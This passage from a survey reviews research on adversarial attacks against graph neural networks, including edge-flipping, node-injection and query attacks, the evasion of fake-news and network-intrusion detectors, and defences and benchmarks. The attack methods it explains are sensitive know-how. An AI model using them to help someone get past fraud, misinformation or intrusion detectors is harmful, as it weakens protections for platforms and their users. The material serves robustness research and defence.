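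The attack's default budget is 50 queries and five flips at the target, and five flips is again generous. With this budget, it made a GCN mislabel more than 80% of the targets on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. RL-S2V, adapted to use the same probabilities, succeeded on at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for comparable results.

Wang, Li and Zhou also proved a bound on the attack's regret, which compares the flips it tries with the best permitted set. After T queries on a graph of N nodes, the total regret grows no faster than

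√N · T^(3/4)

The average regret per query therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, but slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on this average is √N / T^(1/4), which is about 20 for Cora after 50 queries. The margin is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so a bound of 20 guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 1 would take N² queries, or about 7.3 million. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which GNNs generally don't have. The evidence that 50 queries are enough is therefore experimental.

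Queries may be harder to make in practice than in these experiments. An attacker can submit 50 versions of a graph to an online classifier that accepts any graph. On a social network, however, each query would mean changing the account's links and waiting for a new prediction, and the changes might attract attention. Many services also reveal only a label. RL-S2V can work with labels alone, but Wang, Li and Zhou left the label-only case to future work.

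Some attackers can only add nodes and observe the classifier's outputs. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) presents an attack that always links each new node to the target first, then uses a learned policy to choose any further links. The paper argues that earlier methods often coordinated features and links poorly because they chose the features before the links.

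### Sharing real news to protect fake news

Two studies each examined what someone trying to evade a particular kind of detector could change, and simulated the attacks on public data. None of the injection and query studies discussed here, including these two, documents an attack on a deployed GNN.

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, studied detectors that link Twitter users to the news posts they shared and label each post as real or fake. The attacker can't edit posts and can only make some existing accounts share more of them. The study excluded deleting old shares because the platform may keep a record of them. The main experiments used an indirect attack, in which accounts that had already shared a fake story then shared other posts, such as real news. This made the story's neighbourhood in the graph look more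 trustworthy.

The controlled accounts were of three kinds. In the smaller dataset, based on the fact-checking site Politifact, they were

- 100 "bots" with one earlier share each, which could each add one share
- 50 partly automated accounts with more than ten earlier shares, which could each add three
- 20 "crowd workers" with more than 20 earlier shares, all of real news, which could each add five.

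This allows 350 new shares in a graph that already has over a million. A separate Q-learning agent chose the shares for each of the three kinds of account, and all the agents received the same reward for fooling the detector. The attacker could see the whole graph and knew the type of GNN but not its weights.

The table shows the share of targeted fake stories that each detector labelled as real after the attack. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and Gossipcop is a larger dataset of celebrity news.

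| Attack | GCN, Politifact | GAT, Politifact | GraphSAGE, Politifact | GCN, Gossipcop | GAT, Gossipcop | GraphSAGE, Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| New accounts sharing the targets | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Coordinated agents | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The GCN was by far the easiest to fool. The figures for the other two overstate the attack's effect, because they include stories that the detector would have mislabelled anyway. Before the attack, the detectors' overall error rates were between 12% and 20%. Adding new accounts worked about as well as random shares by existing ones, but the new-account attack was a simple baseline that added only 15 users with averaged features.

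Attacks succeeded much less often on popular stories. When ten crowd workers attacked the GCN on Politifact, they succeeded with 30% of stories that had fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with at least 100. Wang, Dou and colleagues advised platforms to watch accounts with good records as closely as obvious bots, since a history of sharing real news makes an account useful to the attacker.

### Hiding malicious traffic among harmless connections

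Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, considered an intruder who has taken over a machine in a company's network. The detector builds a graph whose nodes are network addresses and whose edges are recorded connections, then labels each connection as harmless or malicious. It classifies edges rather than nodes, but does so by combining the vectors that a version of GraphSAGE computes for the two nodes each edge connects.

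This intruder has less information than any of the attackers above. He doesn't know the model's settings, can't see its predictions and can't edit the recorded data. He can only make the machines he controls open more connections, or bring new addresses into the graph by contacting outside devices or taking over more machines. He connects to random machines rather than searching for the most harmful edges.

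Even so, the attacks worked when Galli and colleagues tested them on recordings of botnets and attacks on internet-connected devices, using up to 20 extra connections and up to 1,000 new nodes. Extra harmless connections did the most damage in nearly all cases. Extra malicious connections often became easier to detect beyond a certain number, because together they formed a recognisable pattern. Adding nodes was the least effective attack and made a difference only above 100 new nodes. This differs sharply from the results on Cora, probably because the intruder can't tune the new nodes' features against a model.

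For one botnet, Menti, the detector found all the malicious connections in the clean test data. When the attack added harmless connections, it found only 2.7% on average across attack sizes. Galli and colleagues then trained a second detector on additional harmless connections, which they made by copying real ones and moving their ends to addresses with few links. This detector found 92.6% under the same attack, and its average performance on clean data was slightly better than the original's.

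These training examples closely resemble the attack that the defence handled well, and Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against attacks similar to its examples. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and chose connections with it in mind.

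## 2021 to 2025: finding harmful edges in large graphs

Metattack and the relaxed attack of Xu and colleagues compute a gradient for every pair of nodes. A graph with n nodes has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which for ogbn-arxiv comes to

169,343 × 169,342 / 2 = 14,338,441,153

Fewer than 1.2 million of these pairs have an edge. A list of the edges takes 23 megabytes, but a full adjacency matrix with four bytes per entry takes 115 gigabytes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the relaxed attack would need about a terabyte of memory on this graph. The attack already needed around 20 gigabytes on PubMed, which researchers at the time often called a large graph.

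### Working on a random block of pairs

Geisler and colleagues kept the relaxation, which gives each possible flip a strength between 0 and 1, but applied it to a small random block of pairs at a time. Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), works as follows:

1. Draw a random block of pairs and give each a strength close to zero. For ogbn-arxiv the block holds 10 million pairs, or 0.07% of the total.
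2. Take a gradient step that makes the model's predictions worse, changing only the strengths in the block.
3. Project the strengths back to the permitted range and budget, as in the original relaxed attack. This sets many of them to zero.
4. Drop the pairs with zero strength and draw new ones in their place. If more than half of the block still has some strength, drop the weakest half instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 400 rounds, then adjust the surviving strengths for another 100 rounds without drawing new pairs.
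6. Turn the strengths into whole flips. Try the strongest flips first, then several random draws that use the strengths as probabilities, and keep the most harmful set within the budget.

The extra memory depends on the block size instead of the number of possible edges, and the whole attack fits in about 4 gigabytes on ogbn-arxiv.

In 400 rounds, PR-BCD can draw at most 4 billion pairs, so it never considers most of the possible edges in ogbn-arxiv. It can still succeed if harmful edges are common enough. If one pair in a million were very harmful, the graph would have about 14,000 such pairs, and an average block would contain about ten of them.

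On Cora-ML, where both attacks fit in memory, PR-BCD was about as effective as the original relaxed attack despite sampling. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the original attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD cut it to 64.5%. A greedy version, which makes the flips with the largest gradients in each new block, cut it to 62.2%. But the greedy version was weaker against the Soft-Median-GDC defence, leaving 74.9% accuracy compared with 69.0% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues attributed this to the greedy attack rarely undoing a flip.

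### A loss that doesn't waste the budget

Accuracy changes in jumps, so a gradient-based attack has to increase a smoother loss. The usual choice was cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy works well for attacking a single node, but in a whole-graph attack all the nodes share one budget, and much of it can go to nodes that the model already mislabels.

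The table shows how much three losses rise when an attack lowers one node's classification margin in a two-class task. The floored margin is the second loss that Xu and colleagues used.

| Change in the margin | New error? | Cross-entropy | Floored margin | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 3 | No | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0.005 |
| From 0.2 to −0.2 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| From −3 to −5 | No | 1.96 | 0 | 0.005 |

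Cross-entropy rises most in the last row, where the model was already wrong, while the floored margin rises most in the first row, where the model is still right afterwards. In the worst case, an attack based on the floored margin could use its whole budget on confident predictions without changing any of them.

Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh margin, −tanh(m), where m is the margin. The function tanh maps every number into the range −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, so this loss rises fastest when a node is close to being misclassified. They also proved that attacking the correctly labelled nodes in order of margin, smallest first, is optimal in the simplified case where attacks on different nodes don't interact and larger margins take more flips to overcome.

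With a 10% budget, the relaxed attack on Cora-ML left the GCN with 72.0% accuracy when it used cross-entropy, 66.2% with the tanh margin, and 75.1% with the floored margin. In some runs on other graphs, cross-entropy rose throughout the attack while accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its original level.

A simpler remedy is to leave mislabelled nodes out of the cross-entropy. This worked well in greedy attacks but hardly helped the relaxed one. Once the model mislabels a node, the edge flips that caused the error stop gaining strength, but the projection keeps subtracting from every flip's strength to stay within the budget. After a few rounds those flips are too weak to keep the node mislabelled. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rewards pushing a node slightly past the boundary.

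### Up to 111 million nodes

The largest graph on which Geisler and colleagues attacked overall accuracy was ogbn-products, whose nodes are 2.4 million products. Changing about 2% of its edges, or over a million, pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what an MLP achieves without any edges.

Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in graphs as large as Papers100M, a citation network of 111 million papers whose full adjacency matrix would take up 49 petabytes. The victim model was PPRGo, a GNN that labels each node using one weighted average over the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank scores for it. They derived a formula for how these weights change when the target's links change, so the attack could use PPRGo's own gradients. The attack sampled 2,500 possible links in each of 30 rounds, or at most 75,000 of the 111 million available.

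When allowed to change up to a quarter as many links as the target had, the attack succeeded on around 90% of targets. The success rate fell to 30% when PPRGo used the Soft Median instead of an ordinary average, even though the attack was adapted to that defence. These rates come from samples of about 40 targets, and unlike the smaller experiments, the Papers100M experiment was not repeated with several random seeds.

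Undefended models seem easier to attack on large graphs. With the same relative budget, PR-BCD fooled a fixed GCN on 38% of targets in Cora-ML and 92% in ogbn-arxiv. This may be because each target has far more potential neighbours in a larger graph, but Geisler and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing neighbours by their position

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the search, using the shape of the graph. It attacks one target node at a time and limits the possible flips to links between the target and nodes that hold certain positions in small patterns of links.

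There are 30 connected patterns with two to five nodes, which contain 73 distinct positions in total. The two ends of a five-node path, for example, count as one position because swapping them leaves the pattern unchanged. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each position. It keeps the nodes whose two most frequent positions are the end of a five-node path and a tip of a five-node fork (a path of four nodes with a fifth attached to one of the middle two). It then uses Nettack's linear surrogate to score an edge flip between the target and each candidate, and makes the most harmful flip.

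The idea is that such nodes lie at the edge of the graph, far from most targets, and so probably belong to other classes. Nettack often picks them anyway. They make up 24% of the nodes in Cora but received 77% of Nettack's first flips, and in PolBlogs they make up 9% of the nodes but received 97.5%. This may partly reflect Nettack's known preference for neighbours with few links. In PubMed, however, they make up 20% of the nodes and received 25% of the first flips, and in the blog network BlogCatalog they received slightly less than their share.

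GOttack's advantage over earlier attacks was small. Averaged over budgets of one to five flips, it caused errors on 58% of targets. PR-BCD and SGA, an older attack that searches near the target, each caused errors on 57%. Ngo and colleagues later ranked Nettack well ahead of GOttack in one of their comparisons.

The speed gain was also modest. According to the abstract, GOttack takes about 55% as long as the fastest competitor, but in the detailed results that figure matches only the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, where three other attacks were faster than both. SGA was faster than GOttack on four of the five graphs. Keeping about a quarter of the nodes makes the search at most four times faster, and the time to count positions can grow with the fourth power of the highest degree. The largest graph Alom and colleagues tested was PubMed.

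### Breeding better sets of flips

PR-BCD still scores each flip by a gradient, which can misestimate the effect of a whole flip and of flips that work only in combination. *EvA* (short for "evolutionary attack"), by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, replaces gradients with the genetic search that Dai and colleagues had tried in 2018. It numbers all the pairs of nodes and stores each candidate attack as a list of the pairs to flip. The length of the list is the budget, so memory grows with the number of flips instead of the number of possible edges.

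The search usually starts with 1,024 random lists and runs for 500 rounds. Each round has three parts:

- **Fitness.** EvA applies each list to the graph, runs the model and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better list.
- **Crossover.** It draws two lists at random and keeps the better one as a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way. It cuts both parents at the same random places and joins alternate pieces. With one cut, the lists (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) could produce (a, b, g, h).
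- **Mutation.** It replaces about 1% of the entries with new pairs. At least one end of a new pair must be a node under attack that the model still labels correctly, because further flips at a mislabelled node gain nothing. A mislabelled node can still serve as the other end.

The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora-ML with different versions of the search. The model was trained on only part of the graph, and the budget is a share of the edges attached to the test papers.

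| Attack | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.07 | 81.07 |
| Plain genetic search | 78.86 | 76.86 |
| With targeted mutation | 72.52 | 68.75 |
| With accuracy as the fitness | 54.02 | 48.32 |
| EvA (both changes) | 52.95 | 41.99 |
| PR-BCD | 66.48 | 58.51 |

At a 5% budget, nearly all of EvA's improvement comes from using accuracy instead of cross-entropy as the fitness function. Targeted mutation adds only about one more point at 5%, but over six at 10%. The 5% budget allows roughly 80 edge flips for 281 test papers. EvA's flips caused about 79 new errors, or about one per flip, while PR-BCD's caused about half as many.

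EvA did almost as well when its fitness was the tanh margin, the loss PR-BCD already uses, so a better loss can't explain its lead over PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that PR-BCD gets stuck in solutions that no small adjustment improves, while EvA's crossover and mutation can escape them. EvA also used more of its budget than PR-BCD did on papers with many links and large margins, which an attack that targets the easiest nodes first would skip.

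EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. The unit appears to be percentage points, since the table shows a gap of 13.5 points with 5% of edges changed and 16.5 points with 10% changed. The advantage was smaller in transductive tests on Cora-ML, where EvA led PR-BCD by less than two points with 15% of edges changed and had no lead at 20%.

The table also shows how loose the upper bound from an attack can be. The GCN and the budget are the same in every row, yet the 10% column ranges from 77% to 42%. Testing this GCN with PR-BCD alone would have given 58.5%, which overestimates its robustness. Geisler and colleagues stated this limitation of their own attacks in 2021. It applies equally to the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks on whole graphs mostly used gradients.

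Defended models also lost more accuracy to EvA than to PR-BCD. Training a GCN against EvA's flips raised its accuracy under the 5% attack only from 53.0% to 57.9%. Soft-Median-GDC was the most robust, and EvA had to change at least 20% of the edges to reduce its accuracy below an MLP's.

### Large graphs in parts

On ogbn-arxiv, there are so many possible lists of edge changes that EvA at first found few good ones. Changing 5% of edges lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.2%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then split the test papers into 98 groups of about 500 and gave each group a budget proportional to its number of edges. EvA attacked the groups one after another, each time starting from the graph left by the previous attacks. With the same total budget, accuracy fell to 51.6%.

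Splitting can miss combinations of flips that would harm several groups at once, but it makes each search much easier. It helped EvA on ogbn-arxiv and made no difference on Cora-ML. It also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA. Part of the improvement on large graphs therefore comes from splitting, and other attacks could benefit from it too. Without splitting, EvA and PR-BCD were about equal on ogbn-arxiv at budgets of up to 1%, with PR-BCD slightly ahead at 1%.

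Another test on ogbn-arxiv simulated an attacker who buys 1,000 accounts to influence 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, PR-BCD reduced accuracy on the targets to 64.9%, and EvA reduced it to 59.3%. With a 5% budget, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### When gradients are good enough

For a single target, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so every unsuccessful list of flips would get the same score. EvA therefore uses the tanh margin as its fitness instead. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked Cora-ML papers one at a time, starting with a budget of one flip and raising it to at most ten until the prediction changed. PR-BCD failed on 16 papers and EvA on two.

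PR-BCD outperformed EvA with a budget of one flip, but EvA was ahead with larger budgets. When there is only one flip, it can't interact with others, so an attack loses nothing by judging flips separately, and checking the possible flips systematically has an advantage over random search.

### Attacking certificates and prediction sets

EvA can minimise any quantity it can calculate from the model's outputs, even one with no useful gradient. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used this to attack the certificates from randomised smoothing, which count votes over random copies of the graph. The fitness was the share of Cora-ML papers whose predictions were certified against three deleted links. Drawing new random copies for every list would take far too long, so during the search EvA reused one set of copies and redrew only the entries that each list flipped.

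With 5% of edges changed, the share of papers whose predictions were both correct and certified fell below the MLP's accuracy. The smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked it on labelled papers would not notice the attack. The attack reduces the number of certified predictions without disproving any certificate, and the remaining certificates are valid for the altered graph.

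Other attacks targeted conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of possible classes that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To build the sets, the defender checks the scores the model gives to the correct classes of some labelled calibration nodes. If about 90% of those scores are 0.2 or higher, the set for a new node includes every class that scores at least 0.2. The chosen probability is guaranteed only if the new nodes resemble the calibration nodes, as they would if both came from the same random draw.

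Edge flips can break this condition by lowering the correct classes' scores for the attacked nodes more than for the calibration nodes. EvA searched for flips that made the sets miss the correct class as often as possible, and the share of sets containing it fell quickly as the budget grew. In another version, EvA made the sets larger, and therefore less useful. A set that lists all seven of Cora-ML's classes always contains the correct one but does not narrow the options. Adversarial training slowed the loss of coverage but did not prevent it.

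### Half a million queries

EvA needs no access to the model's weights, which technically makes it a black-box attack. But running 500 rounds with 1,024 lists per round requires about 512,000 evaluations of the model, over 10,000 times the 50 queries that Wang, Li and Zhou allowed for a single target. The split attack on ogbn-arxiv used smaller populations and still needed about 1.3 million evaluations. To measure accuracy, the attacker must also know the correct labels or have a good substitute for them. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries can be unrealistic and leave a version that needs fewer to future work.

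The computation required matters less to a defender testing their own model. EvA can join many altered copies of a graph into one large disconnected graph and evaluate them all in a single pass. On PubMed, it performed about as well as PR-BCD when both had less than a minute. With more time or memory, EvA continued to improve, while PR-BCD gained almost nothing from more rounds or larger blocks. The same edge budgets could therefore probably lower accuracy further than EvA did.

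## 2023 to 2026: what a fair robustness test requires

EvA showed that weak attacks had made many models look more robust than they were. Even with a stronger attack, most tests assume that a node's correct label stays the same however many of its links the attacker changes, and nobody has a direct way to check this for real graphs.

### When new links change the right answer

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) built synthetic graphs for which they could calculate the right answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. A node first gets a random class, then 21 features whose averages depend on the class, and finally its links. The probability of a link is 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between two nodes of different classes. This gives the average node about 3.2 links to its own class and 0.8 to the other, which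 roughly matches Cora.

Because Gosch and colleagues knew these probabilities, they could calculate the more likely class of any node from its features, its links and the other nodes' labels. No classifier can be right more often than one that always picks this class, called the Bayes classifier, so they used it as the reference. They counted an attack as changing a node's correct label if it changed the Bayes classifier's answer.

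A few new links can change which class is most likely for a node. Each link multiplies the odds of the neighbour's class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Suppose a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, so its links favour its own class by 4.2², or about 17.6 to 1. If its features favour the same class by 1.65 to 1, the combined odds are 29 to 1. Two new links to the other class reduce them to 1.65 to 1, and a third reduces them to 0.4 to 1. The other class is now more likely, so a classifier is right to switch to it.

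The table shows the percentage of nodes whose correct label changes when the attacker adds a given number of links to nodes in the other class. K is the distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations. The features in the example above are typical for K = 1.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Two links | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
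| Three links | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| The node's degree | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's degree plus two | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best possible accuracy, features only* | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| *Best possible accuracy, features and links* | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |

In 2018, Nettack's budget was the target node's degree plus two. At K = 1, that budget is enough to change the correct label of almost every node. The K = 1 column may be the most relevant to citation networks, because links add 23 percentage points of accuracy there, close to the 26 points by which a GCN beats an MLP on Cora. The comparison is rough, because Cora has seven classes and its classifiers are far from optimal.

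These figures don't mean that 99.4% of Nettack's successes were spurious. A GCN often misclassifies a node after one or two edge flips, when the original label is still correct, and Gosch and colleagues found many such genuine adversarial examples in the same graphs.

Their definition of a correct label is also debatable. In the synthetic graphs, a node's class comes first and its links follow from it, so forged links make the evidence misleading without changing what the node is. A fraudster who trades with a hundred honest customers is still a fraudster, and a payment service would want its classifier to resist those links. The definition fits a hijacked account better, because the account's label really has changed and a classifier could use the new links to detect that.

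### Over-robustness

A classifier can also be wrong because it keeps its original prediction after the correct label has changed. Gosch and colleagues call such a model over-robust. A model that gives every node the same label is the extreme case, since no attack can alter its output.

To measure this, they counted how many changes a prediction withstands, then how many of those come before the correct label changes. If a GCN keeps its prediction through ten changes but the correct label switches after seven, 30% of its apparent robustness is over-robustness. (The actual measure divides each count by the node's degree and averages over nodes.)

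For a GCN at K = 0.5, with the node's degree as the budget, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. These links affect the correct label as much as any others but disturb the GCN least. All the GNNs tested were over-robust where links mattered.

Part of the cause may be that a GNN uses the features of a node's neighbours, but not their known labels, when it classifies the node. Label propagation, an older method, passes known labels along the links. Applying it to the GCN's output reduced over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

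The pattern looks similar on real graphs, although they have no Bayes classifier to compare with. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to others that all belonged to one wrong class. For half of the papers with a single genuine link, the GCN's prediction did not change even with more than ten false links. They suspect over-robustness but can't prove it.

Under strong attacks, the models ranked in the same order by ordinary robustness as they did when the correct labels were taken into account. Earlier comparisons between models may therefore hold even where the absolute figures are inflated. Under weak attacks, the order could change considerably.

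"Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning" (2023) proves that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when a classifier labels one newly added node. The Bayes classifier has the highest possible accuracy, and it changes its answer exactly when the correct label changes. It is therefore neither fooled by edge changes that leave the correct label the same nor over-robust (keeping its answer after the correct label has changed). The proof doesn't show that a GNN can learn to behave this way.

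### The same dispute over synonyms

Researchers working on text had argued about this earlier, with the advantage that they could ask people to judge the changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* examined two leading synonym attacks and found that their changes often altered the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. It then used human judgements to set stricter similarity requirements for the swapped words and the whole sentences. Under those requirements, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

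For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers judged individual word swaps from several attacks. They generally disagreed that the new word kept the old one's meaning, whether or not they saw it in context. Some attacks took their candidates from the 48 or 50 words that a language model rated most likely to fit the gap, but a word can fit the gap and still change the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "gripping" in "The film was gripping."

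*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that a large fraction of the replacements made by four widely used substitution methods are invalid. One cause is that methods based on WordNet, a dictionary database, ignore which sense of a word the text uses, so they can replace "plot" with "patch" in a film review, even though the two are synonyms only when "plot" means a piece of land.

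Other tests were more favorable to the attacks. When Kuleshov and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify whole texts, the workers did about as well on altered texts as on originals and rated the writing quality about the same. Differences between the attacks may explain part of this, but what the workers were asked also matters. Swapping a word can change the meaning without changing whether a review is positive, and a sentiment classifier's correct answer changes only if the review's sentiment does.

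The 38% for text describes changes that real attacks made, whereas the 9.1% to 99.4% for graphs at K = 1 describes nodes whose label a given number of links would change. Still, researchers in both fields had set budgets without first checking how those budgets affected the correct answer. People can judge individual text examples, but the correct answer for a graph depends on a model of how links arise.

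### Remembering the clean graph

Adversarial training was one of the first defences against edge flips. Xu, Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that it made a GCN more robust. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that such improvements came mostly from a flaw in the test.

The test was transductive, so the model had seen the whole clean graph, including the test nodes, during training. The attacker altered the graph only afterwards. A defender can trivially defeat every such attack by storing the training graph and running the model on that copy instead of the graph that arrives at test time. Edge flips then have no effect on accuracy.

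Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over permitted A′ of errors(f(A′, X; θ)) ]

Gosch and colleagues proved that the trivial program is an optimal solution to this problem, provided the model inside it makes as few errors as possible on the clean graph. The program would be useless in practice because it would also ignore every genuine new link.

Real models don't store the graph, but they can achieve something similar through self-training, which Xu, Chen and colleagues also used. Self-training fits a model to the labelled nodes, uses it to predict labels for all the others, and then trains a second model on both the original labels and the predictions. In a transductive test, the second model therefore trains on predictions that the first model made for the test nodes using the clean graph.

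Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora and found that most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even make the GCN less robust. They then combined both techniques with a more flexible GNN and trained it against an attacker who could change as many links as the graph has. The model's accuracy hardly changed under severe attacks because it had learned to behave like an MLP, matching each paper's words to a memorized label.

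Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of them transductive. *EvA* avoids transductive tests for the same reason. The objection doesn't apply to poisoning in the same way, because a poisoner alters the graph before training, so the model has no clean copy to memorize.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

For a fairer test, Gosch and colleagues removed 10% of the nodes before training and used them as the test set. Adversarial training then worked much better than its record suggested, but the gain depended heavily on the model. Their best results came from GPRGNN, whose output is

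Z = softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H)

- H holds class scores that an MLP computes from each node's own features.
- Â is the averaging matrix from the GCN, and its k-th power mixes in nodes up to k links away.
- The numbers γ₀ to γ₁₀ set how much each distance counts. Training chooses them.

A GCN layer always averages in the same way, so adversarial training can adjust only its weight matrices. GPRGNN can also learn to rely less on links. If all its propagation coefficients except γ₀ are zero, it is an MLP and doesn't use links at all.

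The table gives accuracy on CiteSeer in per cent. The attacker could change 25% of the test papers' links, and each attack targeted the model being tested. "Limited" attacks also cap the changes at each node, as the next subsection explains.

| Model | No attack | Limited attack | PR-BCD, no limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, trained on limited attacks | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
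| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained on limited attacks | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training improved the GCN by 8 to 11 points under attack, but Soft-Median-GDC did better without it. Adversarial training improved GPRGNN by 15 to 19 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The gains varied on the other graphs, with GPRGNN's accuracy under PR-BCD rising from 46.6% to 69.0% on Cora-ML but only from 50.0% to 54.1% on a Wikipedia graph.

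The certificates suggest that much of this robustness comes from relying on the papers' words. Gosch and colleagues used randomised smoothing, deleting 60% of CiteSeer's links in each copy of the graph and adding 1% of the absent ones. Because the graph is sparse, most of the links in each copy were then false. The GCN's accuracy fell to 38.3%, and it was both correct and certified against three added links on 1.7% of papers. For the GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD, these figures were 71.2% and 70.7%. To do so well on such noisy graphs, it must be relying mainly on the words.

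### A limit for every node

A budget for the whole graph lets the attacker rewire some nodes completely. When Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%, a notable number of the papers whose classification it changed had gained more false links than they had genuine ones. By the reasoning above, the correct labels of these papers may well have changed too.

LR-BCD is the first attack on many nodes at once that also limits the changes at each node. The limit is half the node's degree, or a quarter on ogbn-arxiv, rounded down. LR-BCD differs from PR-BCD only in the projection step, which sorts the possible edge flips by strength and accepts them from strongest to weakest, as long as the total budget and the limits at both of the edge's nodes allow. If only part of the budget or a node's limit is left, the flip gets a reduced strength.

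The limits weaken the attack, but it still lowers accuracy considerably. With a 25% budget on Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 48.5% under LR-BCD, which applies the limits, and to 38.0% under PR-BCD, which doesn't.

Limits per node also affect what a model learns from adversarial training. Trained without them, GPRGNN learned to almost ignore the links in a small test graph, and on CiteSeer its coefficients γ resembled those that other researchers had found for graphs with uninformative links. This makes sense, because a node's links are not reliable evidence if an attacker can replace its whole neighbourhood. Trained with limits, GPRGNN continued to use the links.

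A limit of half the degree is still a rule of thumb. In the four-link example at K = 1, it allows two changes, which leave the original class only just ahead. Because the limit is rounded down, if a paper has only one link, it allows no changes to that paper's links. Such papers are common in citation networks and very easy to attack, so the limit excludes some of the most vulnerable targets along with the unreasonable changes.

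### A benchmark of seven attacks

Even with a suitable budget, two attacks are hard to compare if their developers tested them on different models, data splits and targets. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues reran the main attacks on single nodes under one procedure. They tuned every model on validation data, as someone deploying it would, and ran each test three times on each of five random splits. The study took 453,461 training runs on six graphs, including 354,501 for tuning.

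The paper uses seven attacks, six published ones plus its own simple baseline, but sometimes gives the number as six. It gives the number of defences as eight in some places and nine in others, and its results list nine.

In each run they attacked 50 nodes that the model had labelled correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. Nettack's original protocol did not choose any nodes by their number of links.

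The baseline, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate model and no gradients. For each change, it chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's neighbours and cuts the target's link to the one whose neighbourhood contains the most words.

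The table shows the percentage of targets on Cora that each attack made the model mislabel. FGA takes one gradient step per flip, and PGD is the relaxed attack of Xu, Chen and colleagues.

| Attack | GCN, evasion, one flip | GCN, poisoning, one flip | GCN, poisoning, five flips | GNNGuard, evasion, one flip | GNNGuard, poisoning, one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
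| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 63.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 58.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 63.7 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 | 8.4 | 10.3 |

The six published attacks had very similar results. PR-BCD's lead over Nettack in the first column is 2.5 points, less than the variation between runs. All six fooled the GCN about twice as often as the baseline did. The baseline's weakness against the GCN is consistent with the GCN formula, which gives little weight to a neighbour with many links.

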